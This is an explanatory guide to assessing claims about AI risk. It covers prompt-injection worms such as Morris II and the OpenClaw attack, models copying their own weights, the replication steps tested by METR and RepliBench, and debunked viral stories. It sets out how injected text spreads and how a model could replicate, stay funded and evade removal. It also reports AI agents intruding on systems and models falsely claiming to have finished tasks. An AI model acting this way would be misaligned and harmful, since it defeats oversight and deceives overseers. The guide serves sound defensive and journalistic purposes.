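# How to tell serious AI risk claims from speculation about self-replicating code and isolated models

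## What "self-replicating" and "air-gapped" mean

In September 2026 Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, said on CNBC that the head of an AI laboratory had told him of runaway AI agents that "planted self-replicating code all over the internet". Yang said the web had therefore become unusable for testing new models, according to International Business Times' *Andrew Yang Claims Rogue AI Agents Spread Self-Replicating Code Across the Internet* (2026).

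Computer programs that copy themselves have existed since the 1970s. In the last few years, researchers have found several ways that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can take part in the copying. Strictly speaking, an AI system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine and that copy can do the same. News reports use the term much more loosely. It may refer to a paragraph of text that depends on a company's servers or to a hundred-gigabyte file that doesn't rely on anyone else, and these raise different concerns.

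### Weights, inference and agents

A trained language model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and running it to produce output is called inference. The files are large. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model, takes up about 119 gigabytes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that running it required two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing). Renting the pair costs five to eight dollars an hour.

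Qwen is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the file that contains its weights. Air and colleagues also tested Claude and GPT models, which are hosted. Their developers keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send text in and get text back. Neither kind of model can, on its own, copy itself as a program copies a file, because a model normally cannot read its own weights, as Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. A chatbot that says it has copied itself has only generated text.

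That changes once somebody gives the model tools. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions, such as running commands, over many steps. The software that connects them is called a harness or framework. If the agent has a command line on the machine that holds its weights, it can copy them like any other file. An agent built on Claude can't do this, because Claude's weights are in a data centre that the agent reaches only by sending text.

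### Four things called self-replicating

| What spreads | What it copies | Rough size | Who could shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary worm | A program | Hundreds of bytes to a few megabytes | Owners of the vulnerable machines, by patching and cleaning them |
| Self-replicating text | A passage of text, or an image containing one | A few kilobytes for text | The company that runs the model, or the operator of the application |
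| An agent that copies its instruction files | The text files that define the agent | About 50 kilobytes | The company that hosts the model, or the one that hosts the server |
| A model that copies its weights | The weights and the software to run them | Tens of gigabytes and up | Nobody centrally; each machine's owner, copy by copy |

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human input. The Morris worm of 1988 took out a tenth of the internet, according to Urgent Communications' *Zero-click GenAI worm spreads malware, poisoning models*. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Neither worm contained AI. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that such worms exploit a fixed set of software flaws, and that closing those flaws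 has so far been enough to interrupt the spread. An AI agent could write and release an ordinary worm, which would be self-replicating code in the literal sense of Yang's words, but no AI system would have copied itself.

Self-replicating text exploits a different weakness, which is that a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text and can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Security researchers call planting such sentences prompt injection. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) used prompt injection to build a worm, which they called Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988. If G is the model and x is the planted text, then in the simplest case the model outputs its input, or G(x) → x. In the case more useful to an attacker, G(w‖x‖y) → payload‖x, where w and y are the innocent text on either side of x,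 ‖ means "joined to", and the payload is whatever harm the attacker wants done. Because the output includes x, the next model to read it receives x too.

The victims in the experiment were email assistants. One version of the assistant stored incoming mail in a database and looked up old messages when it drafted a reply. When it retrieved a poisoned email for a later reply, the model wrote out private data together with a new copy of the planted text, which was then stored in the next person's database. Another version of the attack hid the text in an image and caused the assistant to forward it. Cohen and colleagues tried three models (Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and the open-source LLaVA). They wrote the email application themselves, ran the victims as virtual machines on their own laptops and used their own correspondence. They therefore showed that the mechanism works, but not how any commercial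 product would fare.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, which has more than 40,000 active installations by the paper's count. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that users typically run on their own computers and that calls on bigger models such as ChatGPT for inference, according to Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026). Plain text files govern each installation. SOUL.md sets out the agent's personality and values, and AGENTS.md sets out its working rules. The framework loads both at the start of every session without checking who wrote them. In the attack, a message in a shared chat led an agent to write the worm's text into its own AGENTS.md. From then on, the agent carried out the planted instructions at each restart and passed them to other agents it met in the chat.

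The team ran 2,250 trials on an isolated testbed, using unmodified OpenClaw software, five models, three routes of infection and three payloads. A trial counted as a success only if the text was saved in the file, ran after a restart and spread to a new peer. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% to 84% depending on the model. Chains reached up to five agents, the most the team tested. When the models had to retype the text, it grew vaguer at each step and the chains averaged three agents. Turning on OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped the worm completely, but none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls switched on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the idea to a worm that spreads between different agent frameworks through stored files.

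On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found the effect in its own models. GPT-Red, an automated attacker it uses to test and train them, had generated injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that all of this happened with simulated tools. The Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS describes the simplest example in *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). An email from a personal trainer's assistant contained a request to answer in Spanish and quote the whole message. The agent did so, and its reply therefore contained the same request. OpenAI knew of no real security incident involving such an injection.

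In these experiments, the text moved and models already running for other people processed it. No model copied itself. The companies that run the models therefore have a good deal of control, because they can train the models to ignore such text. Whoever operates the mail program or the chat also has some control.

An agent that copies its instruction files goes a step further, because the result is a new agent. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and the framework is free to download. If an owner asks an agent to duplicate itself on a rented server, it can open an account with the owner's credentials, install the framework, upload its files and start the program. Two agents then run with the same personality and instructions, and both send their text to the same hosted model, whose weights have not moved.

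Current agents can manage every technical step in that story. Funding the copy is harder, because it needs a server and inference, and somebody has to pay for both once the owner stops. The model's host can also stop the agent by blocking its account, and the server's host can do so by deleting the machine, but they first have to notice it, and it looks much like any other small web application. An agent would be considerably harder to stop if it could move to another provider, or to an open-weight model on hardware that nobody supervises.

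A model that copies its own weights doesn't need an outside inference provider. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, had open-weight models break into deliberately vulnerable machines, transfer their own weights and start up there. Once the transfer was complete, the copy needed nothing from outside. No company can cut off such a model by closing an account, so defenders have to find and disable every copy. Air and colleagues class Morris II as a different threat.

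The size of the model file helps defenders, but researchers disagree about how much. Hintze expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect, because storing and running one takes so much hardware. Air and colleagues are less sure, because moving large models is routine in the AI business, their agents used several different transfer methods, and each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make. Neither side has tested how easily the spread would be detected. The machines in the Palisade experiment had no intrusion detection. They did need suitable GPUs, which few internet-facing servers have, and that limits the spread even if nobody detects it.

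Real cases can mix the kinds. Guan and colleagues built a worm that carries an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU and uses it to devise a new attack for each machine. On computers with a GPU, the worm installs the model. On weaker ones, it installs only the agent software, which sends its queries back to an infected machine that can run the model. "AI worm" is a fair name for this, but headlines also use it for Morris II, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether any weights were copied.

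### Copying, escaping and improving

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's storage. This doesn't count as replication if the copied file is stored but nobody runs it. A model can also replicate without exfiltrating itself. When Qwen copies itself between two rented machines, it isn't escaping its developer's control, because the developer had already published the weights. *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, by Landymore, quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, who names the two steps separately when he warns of a rogue AI able to "self-exfiltrate its weights and copy itself to thousands of computers".

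Some results involve neither step. Claude had the highest success rates in the Palisade study, but it cannot access its own weights, so the researchers had it install Qwen's instead. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* rightly treats those runs as simulated replication. The headline "Claude copied itself" would be wrong, even though Claude broke in and installed the weights.

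Headlines also confuse replication with self-improvement, in which a system makes itself or its successor more capable. Copying a weight file doesn't make a model more capable, because the copy is exact. Hintze argues that a lineage of exact copies cannot evolve, because selection has no variation to work on. To get variation, Hintze built a short program that trains a new model to reproduce the program, errors included. Five of nine flagship models could write a version that worked through two generations. "AI can write self-replicating AI" would be a true headline for that result, but the models that replicated in Hintze's own starting example had learned only to output their own program. They had about 1.2 million weights each, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the number in the Qwen model that Palisade used. Hintze judges that it is technically and economically infeasible for now for a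 large model to reproduce by training its offspring.

Guan and colleagues' worm falls in a grey area. They did not instruct it to improve itself, but it sometimes rewrote parts of its own code to get past a local security control. This can accurately be called adaptation, but not a smarter AI, because the changes were to the program around the model and not to its weights.

### Sandboxes, restricted networks and air gaps

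A sandbox is a computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. A restricted network allows some connections and blocks the rest. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside.

Hintze's experiments used a sandbox because they ran code that nobody had inspected. The programs had no network access, could not start other processes and could write only to their own folders. The sandbox was not an air gap, because it denied the programs permission to use a network rather than disconnecting the computer.

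Guan and colleagues had a live worm to contain, so they used stricter controls. They ran it in virtual machines, blocked outgoing traffic by default, and supplied a stand-in for the internet that served only stored copies of software packages. The controls ran on the host system, where the worm could not alter them. These precautions are strict, but they are still rules on equipment that has network links, so a mistake in the rules could in principle let the worm out. Researchers usually call this kind of setup "isolated", and a reporter who changes that to "air-gapped" adds a claim the researchers did not make.

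### Operational risks and remote scenarios

An operational risk is a harm that existing systems could cause under current conditions. A remote scenario is a harm that needs abilities or conditions not yet shown to exist. Many claims fall between the two. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, from September 2026, presented a remote scenario to general readers. A takeover would require AI systems to spread across well-defended machines and keep themselves supplied while people tried to remove them, but the worm experiments used machines with planted flaws and no active defence. The OpenClaw worm is an operational risk because, although it has only run on a testbed, the software it exploits is in daily use with the protective settings turned off.

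A claim can move from one class to the other as evidence changes. In 2024 the evidence for self-replicating text came from an email program that the attackers had written themselves. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues had it working on a popular product. Weight copying has moved in the same direction. Live Science covered it in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, though the experts in that article worry more about criminals using agents than about agents acting on their own. Claims can also move the other way. A patch can close the route an ordinary worm uses, and OpenAI now trains its models to resist self-replicating injections.

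Reassurances about AI worms can go out of date, just as warnings can. Morris II had not appeared outside the laboratory when IBM published Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems*, and writers still repeat this point about AI worms in general. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified AI worms as a new cyber threat in October 2026. Anyone who wants to write "never seen in the wild" now has to check whether that is still true and say which kind of worm they mean.

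## Tracing a claim to its source and weighing who makes it

A reporter can do much of the checking of a viral AI claim without technical knowledge, because people introduce much of the error when they retell it. The procedure has five steps.

1. Find the earliest version. Follow links, credits and screenshots back until they stop. Open the original again just before publishing, because its author may have corrected it.
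2. Get the full quotation or document, including the sentences on either side and the occasion on which the person spoke.
3. Record how the speaker knows. The speaker may have seen the event, heard about it from somebody else, or inferred it from other facts.
4. Sort the claim. In an incident, something happened to real systems whose owners had not agreed to it. In an experiment, somebody set up the conditions and recorded the result. A thought experiment is an imagined case, and a forecast concerns something that has not happened yet.
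5. Split the claim into statements that can each be true or false, and check them separately.

Every one of these steps can go wrong, and three widely shared stories show how.

### A security test that became a break-in

In June 2026, social media users claimed that an AI had hacked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Some wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach. The AI was Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had released it only to vetted partners, including the NSA.

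The posts drew on an article in The Economist of 14 June. According to Tom's Hardware, few people noticed the article until a quotation from it went viral about a week later. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces the words to an earlier hearing, on 11 June, where Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. According to Warner, General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, had said that Mythos needed hours, rather than weeks, to get into "almost all of our classified systems".

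The Economist quoted Warner accurately, but the quotation doesn't mention a test, so even someone who read all of it could think it described a real intrusion. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, later said on X that it would be a mistake to read the words literally. Joshi thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted not adding caveats.

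Warner had not seen the test. He was repeating Rudd, who, as head of the agency, was probably repeating the people who ran the test. Tom's Hardware attributes the words to Rudd, though the public knows of them only through Warner.

The correction needs tracing too. Straight Arrow explains that the NSA used Mythos in a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, but it takes this from a report in the International Business Times. The NSA has not said what it found. Split into parts, the claim looks like this:

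| Statement | How it stands |
|---|---|
| Mythos got into classified NSA systems | Warner says Rudd told him so; the NSA has published nothing |
| It got into almost all of them within hours | Same single chain; Joshi advises against a literal reading |
| It worked without other tools | No evidence; Joshi doubts it |
| Somebody attacked the NSA from outside | Wrong, if the reports of an internal test are right |
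| The NSA confirmed a breach | False |

The claim that remains is still serious. A fair headline would have been that a senator says an AI model got into most of the NSA's classified systems during the agency's own test. Correcting "the AI hacked the NSA" to "nothing happened" would have been another mistake.

### Screenshots from a social network for bots

Moltbook is a site modelled on Reddit where, in theory, only AI agents post. It opened on 28 January 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents that seemed to want encrypted channels that humans could not read. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes one science website's headline about a threatened "total purge" of humanity.

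Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, looked into the three most viral of these screenshots. Two came from accounts whose human owners were marketing AI messaging apps, as Complex also reports. The third showed a post that did not exist. A reader can't discover either problem from a screenshot alone, so the check is to open the post on the site itself and then find out who owns the account.

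For the posts that do exist, three claims need separate evidence: that an AI wrote the text, that nobody told it to, and that the text reflects a plan. Moltbook's security was too weak to establish even the first. Daily Dot describes evidence that people with the right access key were posting through the site's back end, and a user who published screenshots of how they had directed their own bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". According to Fortune (2026), the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 humans were behind the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no checks to tell an AI from a simple script.

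Even if a bot did ask for a private channel without prompting, Kahn explains, that would be poor evidence of a plan. The models behind the bots learned from huge amounts of human writing, including science fiction and Reddit threads, so such a request is likely to appear on a forum for bots. Their training data probably also included coverage of a 2017 Facebook experiment in which two negotiating chatbots drifted into their own shorthand. The researchers changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, as Dhruv Batra knew first-hand from working on the experiment. Newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in fear.

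Some of the debunking also went too far. A commentator whom Schneier (2026) quotes in *On Moltbook* declared that "nothing happens without explicit human direction", but the evidence is less conclusive. The researcher Ning Li examined six viral Moltbook phenomena and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Complex reports that three led to accounts with irregular posting times, which suggest human involvement, but one showed a mixed pattern and two had too little history to classify.

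There was much better evidence that Moltbook was a security risk than that its bots were plotting. One analysis found hidden prompt injections in 2.6% of posts, and Wiz found an open database containing 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses. Many of the bots could act on their owners' computers, so Kahn judges that they could do real damage whether or not they were plotting anything.

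### A simulation that nobody ran

The best-known older case dates from May 2023, when Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about an AI-controlled drone ordered to destroy missile sites. In his account, a human operator had the final say, but training had rewarded the AI for destroying sites, so it treated the operator's refusals as obstacles and killed the operator. After further training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower instead.

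In this case, the people who spread the story had found its earliest written version. The viral screenshot came from the society's conference report, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). The report referred to "one simulated test", in the wording Willison (2023) copied on 1 June. The full quotation made the false story more believable, because Hamilton had said on stage, "We were training it in simulation", as DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) records. So a reporter who had carefully completed the first two steps would have been more confident in the story than one who had skipped them.

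Hamilton described the test as if he had witnessed it, but he had not. On 2 June the society added a notice saying that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had run no such simulation. A reporter could have exposed the problem by asking Hamilton who ran the test, when, and with what software. Many reporters believed the story, according to Undark, and outlets such as The War Zone had to add the correction to articles they had already published.

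Full Fact admits that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force had run, and it based its verdict on Hamilton's withdrawal of the claim. But Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The Air Force's denial has no bearing on that forecast. Only tests of real systems could provide evidence for or against it.

### Who gains from an alarming claim

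Tracing a claim shows what somebody said and how they knew it, but not whether they had a reason to exaggerate. Many people suspect that AI companies have such a reason. A commentator in Business Today wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI want the public to believe human-level AI is months away because the belief brings "free marketing" and raises the companies' value.

Newport makes a more careful version of the argument in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* Anthropic had said that Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for general release, and a New York Times columnist called the decision a "terrifying warning sign". Newport replied that the ability was not new. Anthropic had credited an earlier model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 exploitable flaws. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which looked to Newport like solid incremental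 progress. Outsiders had also apparently found some of the same flaws using cheap open-weight models. Newport concluded that readers should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until somebody can verify them independently.

Other well-known sceptics agreed. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus objected that Anthropic had tested Mythos with a layer of protection turned off, which made the task easier than a real attack. In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, Schneier said that many smaller models were just as capable.

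The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising the product's power, and few outsiders can check the claim when the company withholds the model. But some disclosures don't fit this pattern. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent. The following week, OpenAI said that two of its models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI was admitting to an attack on another company, and Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion from its own evidence. Newport accepted that the incident was real but blamed OpenAI's recklessness rather than an AI going rogue.

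Anthropic has also made awkward admissions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that the company's risk report revealed 133 million conversations with contractors had taken place without its bioweapon filters, a disclosure that is hard to see as marketing.

Newport's rule therefore works well for a claim that makes a product look good, such as how far one model surpasses the last, and badly for an admission that exposes the company to blame. Such an admission is evidence that the event happened, but not that the company has explained it correctly. Hugging Face could confirm that something broke in, but it could not confirm from its own records what OpenAI had told its models to do.

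Sceptics deserve the same scrutiny. Newport listed two separate checks of the Mythos findings with small models, one from the head of Hugging Face and one from the researcher Stanislav Fort. A reader replied under the article that these were the same experiment, which Fort had run with the security company AISLE and the head of Hugging Face had passed on. The reader also quoted AISLE's caveat that its researchers had given each model the faulty piece of code, often with a hint, whereas a real search starts from a whole program with no hints. AISLE called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone. A quick search for the earliest version would have shown that there was only one piece of evidence, and that it was weaker than it appeared. Hugging Face also has an interest in results that favour open-weight models, because it hosts them.

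Security vendors sell protection against the threats they describe, which gives them a motive to exaggerate. Xcitium's *What the Reported NSA Breach Reveals About the Growing Role of AI* acknowledges that Anthropic disputes key details of the NSA story, but says the case has revealed "an important truth" however the facts turn out. The case can't have revealed much if nobody knows what happened. Wiz is also a vendor, but its motive matters less because its Moltbook finding was about a particular database whose contents could be counted.

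Campaigners and politicians want laws or public attention. Warner's anecdote supported the case he made for mandatory testing at the hearing, which is a reason to look for a second source but not to call the anecdote false. Stewart works in communications at MIRI, according to Fortune (2026). A frightening story about plotting bots would have suited MIRI, so Stewart's debunking deserves extra weight.

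### What outside evaluators can add, and where their independence ends

Outside review is one way to address the problem of motive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate and agreed with its conclusion only because of evidence that had come out since. Among other faults, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

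In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers could not have learned from the public version.

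Evaluators inside a company can also look at models earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking a role as an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had a stake in the argument. According to PBS, one of the two OpenAI models was internal, which at least partly supports Apollo's argument.

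The companies set the terms on which evaluators work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

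METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much redaction can remove. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers got a useful verdict from people who had seen the evidence, but they had to take most of the reasoning on trust.

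In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. The company announced a narrower arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions, and will list the access requests that OpenAI turned down.

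Transluce's terms also bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this restriction matters more for the claims that spread online. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings, but the public will read only about released models. A public report that finds no problems is therefore no evidence about an internal model like the one in the Hugging Face intrusion.

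Apollo negotiated different terms. Its team of six has four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but judges that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

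Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), arguing that employees are the people who tell evaluators what they have missed. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem free to talk to employees, who mostly need prior approval. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

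Money and friendship also limit evaluators' independence. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and says pooled or government funding would be better. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's access at will. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

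These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, since METR has publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence more than once. A deeper problem, which Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, whereas auditors have settled rules for checking accounts. An evaluator's verdict is therefore partly a judgement call, and other experts can't assess it without the evidence. A reporter who quotes a verdict should check which models it covers, what the company removed, and whether the evaluator thinks the removals mattered.

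### Which expert can answer which question

A general expert on AI may know little about the particular event being claimed. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, makes a related point in EconoTimes. She says evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing, and someone who tests only the model may miss what the software around it adds.

A malware analyst, who takes programs apart, is the right person to check a claim that malicious code is spreading. With a sample of the code, an analyst can usually tell whether it copies itself, how it gets from one machine to the next and what it does when it arrives. The analyst can rarely tell from the code alone whether an AI wrote it, and can't tell that way whether a person ordered its release.

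Incident responders investigating a break-in can use the victim's logs and disks to establish when the intruder got in, what it reached and whether it has gone. They may suspect an AI agent from the speed or pattern of the commands, as Hugging Face did, but they generally need records from whoever was running the agent to learn which model it was and what instructions it had.

Model evaluators test what a model can do and what it tends to do. They run it many times under known conditions and record how often it completes a task, how much help it needs and whether it does things nobody asked for. Their results can make a reported event more or less plausible, but cannot establish that it took place. If evaluators get access to the model after a real incident, they can also study why it acted as it did. In July 2026, METR published a list of questions that such an investigation should answer.

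Andrew Yang got his claim about self-replicating code from the head of an AI laboratory. The first step in checking it is to find a malware analyst who has a sample of the code. A politician or chief executive who repeats such a claim can help most by naming someone who has a sample.

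## What a model must do to replicate and spread

A reporter checking a claim that an AI model has replicated also has to ask how far it got, because replication takes several steps and a model can complete most of them without spreading at all. Evaluators divide the process in slightly different ways, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Obtain the weights.
2. Get access to another machine.
3. Move the weights to that machine, or download them there.
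4. Get inference running on it.
5. Obtain money or computing power to keep the copy going.
6. Survive attempts at removal.
7. Repeat the process from the new copy.

A model that gets inference running on a second machine has made one working copy of itself. To spread, it must also keep the copy supplied with resources, survive attempts to delete it, and have the copy repeat the process.

### Where the chain came from

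*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), from METR, formerly ARC Evals, gives an early definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Under this definition, a system is capable of ARA if it can do four things without human help: make money; use money to get more computing power; install its own weights and supporting software on new machines and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy has failed and switch to another.

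The list leaves out stealing the weights because the team wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody leaked or stole a model. This meant assuming that the system might already have its own weights. That assumption fits the present well, since anyone can now download strong open-weight models.

The researchers built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, and gave each of them twelve tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. Others were steps in replication, such as installing a small open model on a rented server, creating a Bitcoin wallet, or writing a script that restarts an agent when its machine reboots. The researchers wanted to measure ability rather than inclination, so when a model refused a task, they replaced its refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan and let it continue.

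The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, then failed at an ordinary difficulty. In a simulated phishing task, one agent researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target, and used that person's details to personalise its email. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but warned that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models.

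METR chose tasks that were easier than replicating in the real world. An agent that fails them almost certainly can't replicate, but one that passes them all still might not be able to, so a headline that treats a pass as proof is wrong. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a 2025 study from Fudan University, notes that METR tested separate abilities rather than every step in one run without human help. It also notes that Anthropic's version of the autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) threat includes exploiting security flaws and deceiving people, so two evaluators who use the term may be testing different things.

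The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a larger set of tests in April 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* started from the outcome, an AI system replicating across the internet, and worked backwards to the abilities it would need. That gave four groups of tasks: obtaining weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources, and persistence, which means keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control. The groups contain 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks. (AISI's announcement gives the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.)

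AISI tested seven leading models and found that none could yet do everything on the list. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. These are "pass@10" scores, which count a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only about one attempt in fifteen at each task would score 50%.

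Some failures may also understate what the models can do. Some models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and some skipped parts of a task that looked ethically dubious. Others claimed to have finished without having done anything, which is a good reason not to accept a model's own claim that it has replicated.

AISI's most recent overall figures are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions, because its tasks are simplified and a model outside the laboratory would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. The figures are now more than a year old and probably understate what current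 models can do.

### What each link requires

Getting the weights of an open-weight model takes one download, which nobody would notice among all the others. A hosted model would have to copy its weights to somewhere the developer doesn't control, which is called self-exfiltration. The copy must be complete and readable, so an encrypted file without its key doesn't count. In RepliBench, models tried to copy weights to another server past defences of different strengths, and they struggled with the more realistic ones. The developer would have a fair chance of noticing a real attempt, because a server that normally sends text would be sending a very large file.

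A model has access to another machine when it can run commands and install software there. It may rent the machine, use a password somebody gave it, or break in. Renting leaves an account and a payment record, while a break-in often leaves failed logins, unfamiliar programs and connections between machines that don't normally communicate. To replicate, the model must also copy itself to the machine. In the AI worm experiment, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines in the average run but copied itself to only 20.4, according to Guan and colleagues.

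The estimated time to move a model's weights, in seconds, is their size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. File sizes are given in bytes, which are eight bits each, so moving 100 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Size of file | At 10 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1,000 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GB | 67 minutes | Under 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
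| 100 GB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1,000 GB | 9 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

These are best cases, in which nothing else is using the connection. When one machine sends the file to another, the sender's upload speed also limits the transfer, and on home connections it is often much lower than the download speed. If the model is open-weight, the new machine can avoid that limit by downloading the file from a public site. The transfer succeeds when the whole file arrives undamaged. Defenders would see a burst of traffic, and such a burst has exposed agents in at least one case. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and discovered that agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations.

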